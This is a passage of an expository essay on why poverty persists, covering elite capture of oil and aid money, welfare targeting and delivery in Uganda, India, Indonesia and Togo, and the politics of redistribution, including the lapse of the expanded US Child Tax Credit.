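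More recent figures suggest that the problem has continued. Inside Climate News' *‘Where’s the Money Going?’* reports that nearly one in four residents of the 15 Brazilian municipalities with the highest oil revenue per person between 1999 and 2024 lives on less than 218 reais ($40) a month. Presidente Kennedy, a town of about 14,600, received nearly 390,000 reais per resident over the period but still lacks basic sanitation in places. These figures do not show how poor the towns would have been without oil, but they show that many people can remain poor even where revenue per person is very large.

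### Offshore accounts

Some of the money that governments lose goes abroad. Andersen and colleagues measured how much money each country's residents held in 17 havens, which are financial centres that specialise in secrecy, such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands. They used confidential quarterly records from 1977 to 2010, held by the Bank for International Settlements, which collects data from banks around the world.

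Rulers can influence how much oil their country pumps, but few can influence the world price. The study therefore measured how haven deposits changed with the price, and compared oil-rich countries with oil-poor ones under similar political systems. When the oil price doubled, haven deposits belonging to oil-rich autocracies rose by 22%, an increase equal to almost 1.5% of those countries' annual output. Doubling the price raised output in oil-rich countries by about 10%, so about 15% of the windfall went into secret accounts. The oil price had no such effect in oil-rich countries that were not autocracies.

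The records do not show who owns the accounts, and the owners could be businesspeople evading tax. But deposits from autocracies also began to rise a few quarters before elections, and rose more for autocracies with a lot of oil, as one would expect if the owners were politicians who feared losing office. The true share may well be higher than 15%, because the main estimate leaves out accounts held through shell companies in other havens, and bank deposits make up only about a quarter of the wealth in havens. The estimate also leaves out whatever the elite spent or invested at home, so the other 85% did not necessarily reach the public.

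In *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022) used the same banking data to study 22 countries that received World Bank aid worth more than 2% of their annual output. In a quarter when a country received aid worth 1% of its output, its residents' deposits in havens rose by 3.4%. Those deposits averaged 2.2% of output, so the increase was worth about 0.075% of output, or 7.5% of the aid. Deposits in other financial centres did not rise.

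The result held when the authors excluded periods of war and natural disaster, which could bring in aid and drive out private money at the same time. Deposits also did not start rising before the aid arrived. Flows to havens were smaller when local firms did more of the work, which makes it less likely that the money was honest local contractors' earnings. Elite capture is the most likely explanation, although the data cannot prove it. Officials need not have stolen the aid itself, because if donors pay for a road that the government would have built anyway, officials can steal the money this frees up.

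The 7.5% applies only to very aid-dependent countries, which received about a tenth of the World Bank's payments. The estimate was about 4% among the 46 countries that received payments worth at least 1% of output, though the true figure could be zero. It rose to about 15% among the seven countries that received more than 3%, which is as high as the estimate for oil in autocracies. Donors' supervision probably helps to protect aid, but it does not seem to be enough where aid is very large relative to the economy.

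### Uganda's school grants

Local officials can take a much larger share of a public programme than these offshore flows suggest. In the early 1990s the Ugandan government allocated every state primary school a small grant per pupil for books, chalk and other supplies, and sent the money through district offices. Reinikka and Svensson (2004), in *Local Capture*, compared the government's payments with the accounts of 250 schools. Between 1991 and 1995 the schools received, on average, 13% of the money. In a typical year, 73% of schools got less than 5% of their grant.

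The money disappeared in the districts, after central government had released nearly all of it and district records confirmed that it arrived. The researchers found no rise in other public spending that would account for it. They heard that local politicians and well-connected citizens met district officials on the day the money came in to decide how to use it, and that much of it paid for political activity and councillors' allowances. Schools in better-off communities got more of their grants, apparently because they were better able to bargain for them. As a result, the poorest children got the least from a programme that looked equal in the national budget.

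After the survey became public, the government began publishing each month's transfers in national newspapers. By 2001 schools were receiving about 80% of their grants. In a later study, Reinikka and Svensson found that schools closer to a newspaper outlet had improved more. The story became a popular example of how publicity can defeat corruption cheaply.

Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, objects that much else changed in those years. The government stopped sending districts a single sum they did not have to account for, and began paying each grant into a separate bank account. It abolished compulsory school fees in 1997, which nearly doubled enrolment and made school funding a national political issue. Foreign donors made their support conditional on audits and on most schools receiving at least half of their grants. Between 1995 and 2001, the share of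 grant money that reached schools rose about 14 percentage points more in schools with newspapers than in those without. That gap is far smaller than the total improvement of about 60 points, though it does not capture the whole effect of publicity, since news also spread by radio and word of mouth.

Hubbard also points out that the real value of the missing money fell by only 12%, because the grants had become much larger. Officials still took about as much as before, but nearly all of the additional money reached schools. His figures imply that the amount schools received rose from less than 2 billion shillings to almost 32 billion, before adjusting for inflation.

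In *Fighting corruption does improve schooling*, Kuecken and Valfort (2015) reanalysed the original data and confirmed that the newspaper campaign reduced capture. They also found that it raised enrolment, but only when they used a more accurate count of pupils, and they could not confirm the original claim that children learned more.

### When capture is small

Local elites do not always take much. In *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, Alatas, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2019) studied several welfare programmes in Indonesia and ran an experiment that varied how much influence village leaders had over who received a cash transfer. Relatives of people in formal positions, such as village heads, were somewhat more likely to receive benefits from some programmes. But the paper estimates that eliminating this favouritism would increase the programmes' welfare gains by less than 1%. Leaders' families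 were few and only slightly richer than their neighbours, so favouring them reduced those gains only a little.

The study covers who got onto the lists and who received benefits, but not all the ways a programme can lose money. Olken (2006), in *Corruption and the Costs of Redistribution*, estimated that at least 18% of the rice in an Indonesian subsidy scheme disappeared before it reached households. Still, the finding is useful evidence against the idea that village elites will always take whatever the state sends. Small payments to many named households offer much less to steal than a district's entire school budget.

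### What makes capture large

Money is easier to take when it comes from a few places that the government controls, such as an oil terminal, than when it is spread across a million cocoa farmers. In Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian's comparison, countries that exported more fuel and minerals had weaker institutions, but exports of food and other farm products had no consistent effect. Similarly, Andersen and colleagues found some evidence that higher mineral prices increased deposits in havens, but no increase when prices rose for farm products and other goods that governments do not usually control.

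Secrecy makes it safer to keep the money. Andersen and colleagues also describe how the French oil company Elf paid the leaders of four African countries, including Gabon and Angola, 20 to 60 cents for every barrel it pumped there. The payments passed through a bank that Gabon's president had set up for the purpose, and its staff systematically destroyed the records. Since 2009, havens have had to share more information with foreign governments. Yet the estimated leakage of World Bank aid is about the same before and after then, although the figures for the later years are imprecise. Such reforms may do little for poor countries whose governments do not want to find the money.

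Capture is also easier when people do not know what they are owed. Most Ugandan parents and teachers had never heard of the school grant. Teachers did know their salaries, and officials were more careful with that money because missing pay would have caused an outcry. Even so, about 20% of the salary money in 1993 went to "ghost" teachers, who did not exist and so could not complain. In a 2004 survey by a local bulletin in Campos dos Goytacazes, two-thirds of residents underestimated how much oil money the city received each month.

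The best evidence that information helps comes from a randomised experiment in more than 550 Indonesian villages, reported in *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment* (Banerjee, Hanna, Kyle and colleagues, 2018). In some villages, the government mailed eligible households cards telling them about the subsidised rice they could buy. Households in those villages received 26% more subsidy than households in villages without cards.

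People also need some power to act on what they know. In Uganda, an evaluation of a related grant for school buildings found that publicity worked only where people were literate and assertive enough to complain. In very poor communities, officials could buy off the people who might have objected. Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian doubted for similar reasons that transparency would be enough in Nigeria, where decades of military rule had left few institutions able to enforce it. They proposed that the government pay the oil revenue directly to citizens. They expected corruption and inefficiency in these payments too, but thought they would still be much better than leaving the money with officials.

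## What must a government be able to do before it can pay its poorest people?

Paying citizens directly keeps money away from the ministries and district offices where much of it has disappeared, but the government then has to identify each person, list the country's households, decide which of them qualify, give each one an account or another way to be paid, deliver the money, and correct mistakes when people complain. A failure at any of these steps can leave a poor person unpaid.

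State capacity is a government's ability to tax, identify people, pay them and enforce its rules. The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson divide it into fiscal capacity (the ability to raise taxes) and legal capacity (the ability to enforce contracts and protect property). Both need investment, for example in tax inspectors and courts, and the benefits may come after the politicians who funded it have left office. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) adds that developing countries often have adequate laws and policies but carry them out badly.

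*Why Do Developing Countries Tax So Little?* (Besley and Persson, 2014) reports that low-income countries typically collect 10% to 20% of their output in taxes, while rich countries collect about 40% on average. Governments of poor countries therefore have less money to pay out, and they also know less about their people. Rich countries tax wages using employers' records, which also help them decide who needs benefits. Where most people farm or trade informally, the government has no record of what they earn.

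### How many people do governments reach now?

Social protection includes cash transfers, pensions, unemployment benefits and school meals. The World Bank's *State of Social Protection Report 2025* gives these averages:

| Country group | Share of people who receive a benefit | Spending as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 25% | Under 2% |
| Lower-middle-income | 42% | 3.7% |
| Upper-middle-income | 61% | Over 6% |

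The benefits are often very small, averaging 11% of poor people's income in low-income countries. Coverage of the poor in those countries rose by 17 percentage points between about 2010 and 2022, but at the present pace it would take until 2043 to cover everyone in extreme poverty.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, puts coverage in 2023 at 9.7% in low-income countries, 85.9% in high-income countries and 52.4% worldwide, according to the dashboard *World Social Protection*. Its figure for low-income countries is lower than the World Bank's partly because the ILO counts only cash benefits, while the Bank also counts school meals and everyone who lives with a recipient.

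### Identity and a list of households

Without reliable identification, one person can claim a payment twice, and an official can claim on behalf of people who do not exist. About a billion people had no official proof of identity, including some 40% of people in low-income countries, according to a World Bank estimate that Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022) cite in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India’s Welfare Programs*. India began issuing Aadhaar numbers, which it links to fingerprints and other physical traits, in 2010, and had issued about 1.3 billion by 2021. For 8% of holders, this was their first identity document.

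A government needs a social registry to identify its poorest people, because an identity number does not show whether its holder is poor. The registry lists households, their members and their living conditions. Some countries still have no registry, and existing ones go out of date as people move, marry and die. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) note in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* that only half of the poorest countries had completed a census in the previous ten years.

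### Predicting who is poor

Many governments choose recipients with a proxy means test, which predicts a household's consumption from traits an interviewer can see or check. Statisticians first survey a few thousand households in detail and fit an equation such as

ln(*c*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *e*

Here *c* is consumption per person, each *x* is a trait such as family size or owning a radio, and each *b* is the weight that best fits the survey. *e* is everything the traits leave out, such as an illness, a debt or money from a cousin abroad. Interviewers then ask every household about the traits, and households whose predicted consumption is below a cutoff qualify.

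The exclusion error, the share of eligible people whom a programme misses, tends to be large because the predictions cluster around the average. A family that is poor because the father fell ill gets the same score as a healthy family with the same house and number of children. Suppose the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve, 20% of households are poor, and the traits explain half of the variation. Then only about 12% of households will have predicted consumption below the poverty line. Even if all of them are poor, the test misses two-fifths of poor households. The government can raise the cutoff until 20% qualify, but it will then pay some households that are not poor and still miss many that are.

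*A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) assessed such tests with survey data from nine African countries. The standard versions screened out many people who were not poor, but they also excluded many who were, and they were especially bad at finding the poorest. Versions that fit the equation to poorer households instead of the average one generally did better. But even with a budget that could have ended poverty if the government had known everyone's consumption, no method cut the poverty rate by more than about a quarter. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* reaches a poverty rate of 1% with similar information because it allows a much larger budget.

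The tests may perform worse in practice than these studies suggest, because the surveys contain errors. CERDI's *A very poor means test?* finds that correcting for errors in recorded consumption raises the rate of targeting mistakes by 10% to 34% at a fixed poverty line of $1.25 a day. The correction makes little difference when a programme aims for the poorest 30%.

### Payment cards in Andhra Pradesh

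Even after a government has decided whom to pay, officials can take the money before it reaches them. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, a public scheme guaranteed each rural household 100 days of paid work a year, and the state paid wages into post office accounts. Many workers, especially those who could not read, left their documents with the local official who recorded their work, and the official withdrew the cash for them. If a worker had earned 100 rupees, the official could report 150, hand over 90 and keep 60. Some officials also reported work by people who had done none.

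The state then hired banks to deliver wages and pensions. The banks opened accounts for recipients, took their fingerprints and gave them cards. A woman from the village, working for the bank's contractor, read the card with a small machine, checked the recipient's fingerprint, paid out the cash and printed a receipt.

Muralidharan and colleagues persuaded the state to introduce the cards in an order set by lottery. They compared 112 subdistricts that got the cards early with 45 that got them about two years later. Some 19 million people lived in the study area, so the trial tested what a government could do at full scale, which small charity-run pilots cannot show.

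In the subdistricts with cards, households' earnings from the jobs scheme rose by 24%, although the government spent no more on it. Leakage fell from about 31% of spending to 18%. In pensions, where officials had been stealing much less, it fell from about 6% to 3%. Workers also got their wages six to ten days sooner and spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment. The researchers estimate that the new system saved $38.5 million a year in leakage from the jobs scheme, more than nine times what it cost to run there.

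In villages that switched to the new system, payments came faster even to people without cards, but leakage fell only among people with cards. This comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that local delivery made payments faster and fingerprint checks reduced theft.

After two years the cards covered only about half of payments. The village agents paid everyone else by hand, using paper records. This left some room for fraud, but people without cards still got their money. The project started in 2006, but by late 2009 the banks in eight districts had made so little progress that the government replaced them. Local officials who profited from the old system tried to influence hiring or delay the change. Andhra Pradesh overcame this because its administration was more capable than those of many Indian states and its senior officials made the cards a priority. VoxDev's *Smartcards for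 smarter payments* warns that others may struggle to do the same.

### Lost rations in Jharkhand

Jharkhand, a poorer state in eastern India, tightened its checks on subsidised grain by requiring recipients to prove their identity with a fingerprint scan whenever they collected it from a ration shop. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) concludes that corruption fell, but that 1.5 million to 2 million legitimate recipients lost their benefits at some point during the reforms.

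The study's first working paper, from 2020, describes a randomised trial in an area with 15 million recipients. Fingerprint scans alone did not reduce leakage. They made collecting grain slightly more costly for the average recipient and cut benefits by 10% for people who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number. Scans could not stop the main kind of theft, because a shopkeeper could check a customer's fingerprint, hand over four kilos of grain and still record five.

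The state then used the scan records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have, and sent it that much less. Leakage fell sharply, but recipients also got less grain, presumably because shopkeepers passed on part of the cut. The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors, who judged the reform "pain without gain", argue that this episode was too short to change their verdict. Muralidharan and colleagues defend their reading of the results, but both sides agree that the reform harmed genuine recipients.

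Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards between 2016 and 2018 to remove "ghost" households from its lists. About 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to real households, according to The Wire's report on a sample survey for the same study.

The results in the two states differed in large part because of what happened when a check failed. According to the Center for Global Development, a scan can fail because the fingerprint does not match, the connection drops or the server is overloaded. Andhra Pradesh could fall back on paper fingerprints or a trusted local official. Recipients in Jharkhand were supposed to be able to use a password sent to their phone, but few had a working number linked to their Aadhaar account. A failed check was also more serious in Jharkhand because the benefit was food. Indian newspapers reported starvation deaths in households that had lost their rations because they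 could not link an Aadhaar number to their card.

### Finding out who was missed

If the state wrongly cancels a person's card, that person needs someone with the authority to restore it. But the official who hears the complaint may be the one who took the money. Central records often do not reveal the problem. For example, they may show how much grain the state sent to a shop but not how much customers took home.

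Muralidharan and colleagues recommend that governments keep asking recipients in real time whether their benefits arrived, so that officials can find and fix exclusion quickly. They also want independent household surveys to include questions about Aadhaar. Both proposals are sensible, but there is much less evidence on how to run a good complaints system in a weak state than on how to deliver payments. Neither Indian trial varied how the state handled complaints.

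### Togo's phone payments

Togo had no social registry when the pandemic began in 2020, and its last census was nine years old. It did have a recent voter list and two mobile phone companies that offered mobile money, which lets people send and receive payments on a basic phone. In April the government launched Novissi, an emergency programme that used both. Anyone with a voter card could apply by dialling a code. The first phase paid informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, about $20 a month for men and $22.50 for women. It reached roughly 510,000 people without face-to-face contact.

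The government and the charity GiveDirectly then wanted to reach the rural poor, and Aiken and colleagues helped them choose recipients. The researchers first used satellite images, which show signs of wealth in buildings and land, to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons. Within those cantons, they then used a machine-learning program to predict each phone user's poverty from records of calls, texts and other activity. They had surveyed 8,915 phone users and trained the program to find the patterns that distinguished the poorer from the richer.

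The programme had enough money for 29% of people in these cantons. The phone method missed 53% of the poorest 29%, compared with 59% to 78% for the other methods available to Togo at the time. The worst of these was the first phase's rule, informal work, which would have missed more of the rural poor than a lottery. These figures cover only people with phones, and they are based on a proxy means test because the survey did not measure consumption. In a simulated national programme that used real consumption data, the phone method missed 50% of the poorest 29%, compared with 37% for a proxy means test. Togo could not have used such a test in 2020 because it would have had to interview every household first.

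Many people dropped out before the algorithm assessed them:

| Requirement | Share who met it |
|---|---|
| Had a voter card | 83–98% of adults |
| Had access to a phone | 50–85% |
| Had used the phone recently enough to get a score | 72–97% of registrants |
| Tried to register | 35–46% of eligible voters |
| Completed registration | 72% of those who tried |
| Got selected by the algorithm | 47% of the poorest phone users |

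These groups overlap, since people without a phone could hardly try to register. Multiplying only the last three rows gives a rough estimate that 12% to 16% of the poorest voters in the area got the money. This assumes the poorest were as likely as anyone else to complete registration, which is optimistic because registering required some reading and took four attempts on average. In rural Togo, only 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men.

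Novissi was still a considerable achievement, because it quickly paid large numbers of people when the state had almost no information about them. But a perfect algorithm would have raised the estimate to only between 25% and 33%.

### Can AI and mobile money replace the missing steps?

The best recent evidence comes from southern Bangladesh, where GiveDirectly used phone records to choose 22,000 households for payments of $300. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared this method with a proxy means test and with meetings at which villagers ranked their neighbours by wealth. They listed 106,000 households and measured the consumption of about 5,000 to see which method best identified the poorest 21%. The proxy means test was the most accurate and the village meetings the least, though villagers preferred the meetings and thought them fairer.

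Phone records can still be the better choice because they cost almost nothing per additional household. A proxy means test, which relies on interviews, typically costs about $4 per household, and that money comes out of what the programme can give away. In a presentation of the study, Blumenstock and colleagues calculate that at this price phone records would do more good in Bangladesh if the programme had less than $15 to spend per household screened. With a larger budget, the extra accuracy of the interviews is worth paying for. The study estimates that phone records would be the best method for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes worldwide.

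These methods save governments from interviewing everyone, but the models must still be trained on a good household survey. A model trained in one country does not work in another. In Togo, when the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were among the poorest fell by 10% to 14%. That drop cancelled most of the advantage over choosing the poorest areas.

Phone records also show some kinds of poverty better than others. Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, tested them in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. For consumption it ranged from 0.09 to 0.54, for food security it was no higher than 0.17, and for income it was about zero. So the method may find families that have been poor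 for years but miss families that have just run out of food. The two best machine-learning techniques were about equally accurate, which suggests that the main limit may be the information in the records, in which case more powerful AI would help less than better data.

Satellite images cover everyone, including people without phones, but they cannot distinguish between neighbours with similar houses. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates that cutting poverty in Togo to 1% would cost 24% less if payments were based on satellite data alone than if everyone received the same amount. Using satellite data alone would cost 18% more than using survey data. Adding the images to survey data would save another 6%.

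People without phones are the hardest to reach through a fully digital system. In Afghanistan, Aiken and co-authors (2023) found that phone records identified very poor households well if the programme counted every household without a phone as very poor. That rule settles who qualifies, but someone must still find those households and bring them cash or a phone.

Mobile money can replace a bank branch or a post office if there is a phone network and a nearby agent with enough cash. It cannot fund the payments or make officials answer complaints. Where most people are poor, a government can avoid mistakes in choosing recipients by paying everyone in an area, but it still has to know who lives there and find out whose payment did not arrive.

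## Why do governments that could end poverty at home not do it?

Some governments have not ended poverty among their own citizens, even though they have enough money to do so and the means to deliver it. This is surprising in a democracy, where poor people can vote and many other voters also earn less than the average income.

### The voter in the middle

*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) describes a country that taxes all income at one rate and shares the revenue equally. The voter with the middle income decides the rate, because half of the other voters want a higher one and half a lower one. A few very large incomes usually pull the average above the middle income, so this voter gets back more than they pay. But the voter does not want to tax everything, because people work less when taxes rise, which leaves less to share.

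Suppose that five people earn $10, $20, $30, $40 and $100 a day, so the mean is $40. In a simplified version of the model, a tax at rate *t* pays for an equal payment of *ȳ*(*t* − *t*²/2) to each person, where *ȳ* is the mean income and *t*²/2 is the loss from reduced work. A voter with income *y* then prefers the rate

*t* = 1 − *y*/*ȳ*

or no tax if their income is above the mean.

| Income before tax | Preferred tax rate | Income with a 25% tax |
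|---|---|---|
| $10 | 75% | $16.25 |
| $20 | 50% | $23.75 |
| $30 | 25% | $31.25 |
| $40 | 0% | $38.75 |
| $100 | 0% | $83.75 |

A rate of 25% beats any other by at least three votes to two. If the richest person's income doubled to $200, the mean would rise to $60 and the middle voter would want a rate of 50%. Democracies should therefore redistribute more as inequality rises.

The result also depends on who votes. If the two poorest people don't vote, the person earning $40 decides, and there is no tax. Meltzer and Richard (1983) therefore expect the size of government to change when the right to vote changes.

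Evidence for the median voter model's main prediction is weak. Gouveia and Masia (1998), in *Does the Median Voter Model Explain the Size of Government?*, tested it using data from American states for 1979 to 1991 and found little support. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, note that other studies have often rejected it too.

*Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2015) found that when countries became democracies, taxes rose as a share of output and more children went to secondary school, but there was no consistent effect on inequality. Inequality tended to rise afterwards where a few people owned much of the land, where the economy had already moved well beyond farming, or where the middle class was not much richer than the poor. Inequality data are poor in many countries, so the study could have missed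 a modest effect. Still, higher taxes do not necessarily help the poor, because a government can spend the money on what middle-income voters want.

### Unequal influence

The right to vote does not give everyone the same power. In a VoxEU summary of their research, Acemoglu and colleagues explain that elites who lose legal power can make up for it in other ways, such as lobbying or gaining control of political parties.

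Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure unequal political influence in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected opinion polls on 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002 and checked which changes the government adopted. After they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the views of middle-income people had almost no effect on what was adopted.

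J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien objected in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got the result they wanted only 53% of the time, so Gilens and Page probably understated the influence of middle-income Americans. Poor people did much worse. Proposals that only they supported passed about 19% of the time, roughly half the rate for proposals that only the rich supported.

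### Beliefs about who deserves help

Many voters who could gain from redistribution oppose it because they think it rewards people who do not work. Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser report in *Fighting Poverty in the US and Europe* (2004) that 60% of Americans, but only 26% of Europeans, said poor people were lazy. European governments also spend more on welfare, but this does not prove that beliefs shape policy, since living under a smaller welfare state may also shape beliefs.

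An experiment gives better evidence that beliefs about recipients matter. Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen, in *Crowding Out Culture* (2014), asked Danes and Americans about a man receiving welfare. They told some people that he was healthy but did not want a job, and others that he had always worked until an injury stopped him. Support for helping him depended heavily on which description people read, and the difference between Danes and Americans almost disappeared once they had this information.

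### Does targeting the poor cost votes?

In the example with five incomes, the middle voter supports the tax because everyone gets a payment. If only the person earning $10 received a payment, the other four would pay for it and get nothing back. A programme that spends every dollar on the poor could therefore have a smaller budget and help them less.

*The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme, 1998) compared 11 rich countries in the mid-1980s. It found that countries that concentrated benefits on the poor reduced inequality less than countries such as Sweden, which also gave generous benefits to the middle class and spent much more overall.

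The pattern has not held up well. In *The Paradox of Redistribution Revisited* (2013), Ive Marx, Lina Salanauskaite and Gerlinde Verbist used newer data from more countries and found only a very weak relationship between targeting and redistribution. If anything, countries that targeted more also redistributed more, especially when they spent a lot. Targeting may reduce support for a programme, but it does not mean the programme will fail.

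### Rulers who need few supporters

Autocrats do not need the middle voter's support. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain autocrats' behaviour with selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend. If the support of 1,000 generals and officials is enough to stay in office, the ruler can give each of them $100,000, which is worth far more to them than a new clinic. If the ruler needs five million voters, the same money comes to $20 each, and clinics or roads may win more support. Members of a small ruling group are also loyal when many other people could take their places, because the ruler can easily replace them and a rival who took power might not include them.

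Equatorial Guinea, where the ruling family grew rich on oil while most people stayed poor, fits the theory well. China fits less easily, because extreme poverty almost disappeared there under a party that never faced a competitive national election. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) also found that most of the book's statistical results vanished when they properly controlled for other features of democracy. The size of the coalition may matter, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of free elections and a free press.

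### The expanded US Child Tax Credit

The United States briefly ran a programme that greatly reduced child poverty, then let it end. The Child Tax Credit lowers the income tax of families with children and pays cash to some who owe little tax. Before 2021 it was worth up to $2,000 per child, but the cash part could not exceed 15 cents for each dollar a family earned above $2,500.

In March 2021 Congress raised the child tax credit for one year to $3,600 for each child under six and $3,000 for each older child, and made the full amount available to parents with no earnings. A single parent earning $10,000 with children aged three and seven could now get $6,600, up from $1,125. The government paid half of the credit in monthly instalments from July to December.

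US child poverty fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021, the lowest rate on record, according to the Census Bureau's *Expansions to Child Tax Credit Contributed to 46% Decline in Child Poverty* (2022). These figures use the supplemental measure, which counts tax credits. In 2022, after the expanded child tax credit and pandemic stimulus payments had ended, the rate rose to 12.4%. More than five million more children were in poverty than in 2021, as Burns (2023) reports in *Poverty Measure That Includes Government Assistance Increased to 12.4% in 2022*. The rate was 13.4% in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026).

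The government has since corrected an error in the poverty lines behind these figures. *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) finds that the correction changes the overall poverty rate by at most 0.3 percentage points in any year and does not meaningfully change the trend.

The end of the expanded credit does not explain the whole rise. Sharon Parrott heads the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research group that wanted Congress to renew the expansion. In *Record Rise in Poverty Highlights Importance of Child Tax Credit*, she says renewal would have kept the 2022 rate to about 8.4%. Stimulus payments of $1,400 per person had kept about as many children out of poverty in 2021 as the expanded credit did.

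The National Academies' *Pathways to Reduce Child Poverty* (2026) estimates that the expansion reduced child poverty by only 1.7 percentage points in 2021, because other pandemic aid had already lifted most poor children above the poverty line. The effect would be larger in an ordinary year. In a simulation based on 2018, a similar permanent credit reduced child poverty from 11.1% to 6.5%, before accounting for changes in how much parents work.

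### Why Congress did not renew it

The country could afford to expand the credit, which cost about $100 billion a year, or roughly 0.4% of national output. The tax authority could also deliver it. Monthly payments started four months after the law passed, and the National Academies estimate that tax credits reached about 84% of eligible children that year. Poorer families and those who had not recently filed a tax return were more likely to miss out. That was a reason to improve delivery, but it did not decide the vote.

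In November 2021 the House of Representatives passed the Build Back Better bill, which would have extended the expansion for another year. All Republicans opposed it, so the Democrats, who held half the seats in the Senate, could not lose a single vote. On 19 December, Senator Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, announced that he would vote no, citing inflation and cost (Nagle and Pecorin, 2021, *Manchin says he's a 'no' on Biden's Build Back Better*). The expansion was helping over 90% of children in his state, according to an estimate reported by the Lilly Family School of Philanthropy.

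The official cost estimate for the credit in the bill was $190 billion because most of the expansion would last only a year. Making it permanent would have cost about $1.19 trillion over ten years, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *A Permanent Build Back Better Act Could Cost $4.8 Trillion*. The Congressional Budget Office projected that a version of the bill that made various temporary policies permanent would add $3.0 trillion to deficits. Critics were right that the short extension hid the probable long-term cost.

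Yet Congress could have raised taxes to pay for the credit. Worries about debt also did not stop a later Congress from passing a tax law in 2025 that official forecasters expected to add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. That law raised the maximum credit to $2,200 but left about 19 million children without the full amount, according to CBPP (2026).

Kevin Corinth, an economist who opposed the expansion of the child tax credit, told the Senate that it had probably contributed to high inflation. The expansion may have raised inflation slightly, but it was a small part of a $1.9 trillion relief law. Corinth also argued that it would discourage work. The old credit rewarded parents for taking a job, while the new one paid them the same amount whether they worked or not.

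Corinth, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *The Anti-Poverty, Targeting, and Labor Supply Effects*, estimated that permanently expanding the Child Tax Credit would lead 1.5 million working parents (2.6% of them) to stop working. After accounting for those departures, they estimated that child poverty would fall by at most 22% and deep child poverty would not fall at all. Other forecasts of the number who would stop working ranged from about 150,000 to 413,000.

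The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Short-term effects of the expanded Child Tax Credit* describes a study that found no such drop in parents' workforce participation in 2021. But few people would give up a job for six months of payments, so this result does not settle what a permanent credit would do. The National Academies' simulations are more useful because they allow for a range of reactions to permanent changes. In these simulations, reduced work offset no more than 16% of the fall in child poverty.

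Beliefs about who deserves help also played a part. Manchin objected that the credit had "no work requirement, no means testing", PolitiFact reported, but it did shrink at higher incomes. He also reportedly told colleagues in private that parents might spend the money on drugs (JURIST, *Congressional holdouts cause increased child tax credit to lapse for 2022*, 2022). In Census Bureau surveys, nearly half of recipients said they spent it on food, and four in ten said they used it for housing costs or utilities. These answers don't support his fear, though people may not admit to misusing money.

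The expanded credit ended even though it benefited most families with children, including many in the middle class. Its expiry date made it easier to stop, because opponents only had to block a bill to extend it. To cut Social Security, the US public pension scheme, they would have to get a bill through Congress.

### The commitment problem

A permanent law would have been harder to end, but no legislature can prevent a later one from changing it. Alaska's politicians, for example, have cut the dividend the state pays residents from its oil wealth. A commitment problem arises when people cannot trust a promise because its maker will later have the power and the motive to break it.

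Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use this problem to explain the spread of democracy in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their model, a rich elite governs, and the poor can threaten revolution only occasionally, for example during a war or slump. The elite can promise to share its wealth, but once the danger passes, it has no reason to keep sharing it.

Suppose the elite promises the poor $100 a year for ten years, but the poor expect to be able to threaten a revolution in only two of those years. The elite has no need to pay in the other eight, so the poor should count on receiving only $200. If they think a revolution would bring them $500, the promise will not stop them. The right to vote might bring them $60 a year, but if they can keep it for all ten years, it is worth $600, which is more than they expect from a revolution. The elite therefore gives up some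 of its power by extending the vote, because this is the only way to make its promise believable.

Some historical evidence supports the theory. In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote when revolutions had recently broken out in nearby countries. But a ruling elite can sometimes make lasting concessions without giving up power. Germany introduced health insurance for workers in 1883, when its parliament could not choose or dismiss the government, and the system still exists. Voting rights are not completely secure either, since an army can overthrow an elected government.

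### When redistribution grew

Wider voting rights have often led governments to do more for poorer people. In *Growing Public* (2004), the economic historian Peter Lindert shows that in 1880 even the most generous governments spent only about 1% of national output on welfare, pensions and health care. Spending rose over the next 50 years as more people gained the vote, although populations were also ageing and becoming richer.

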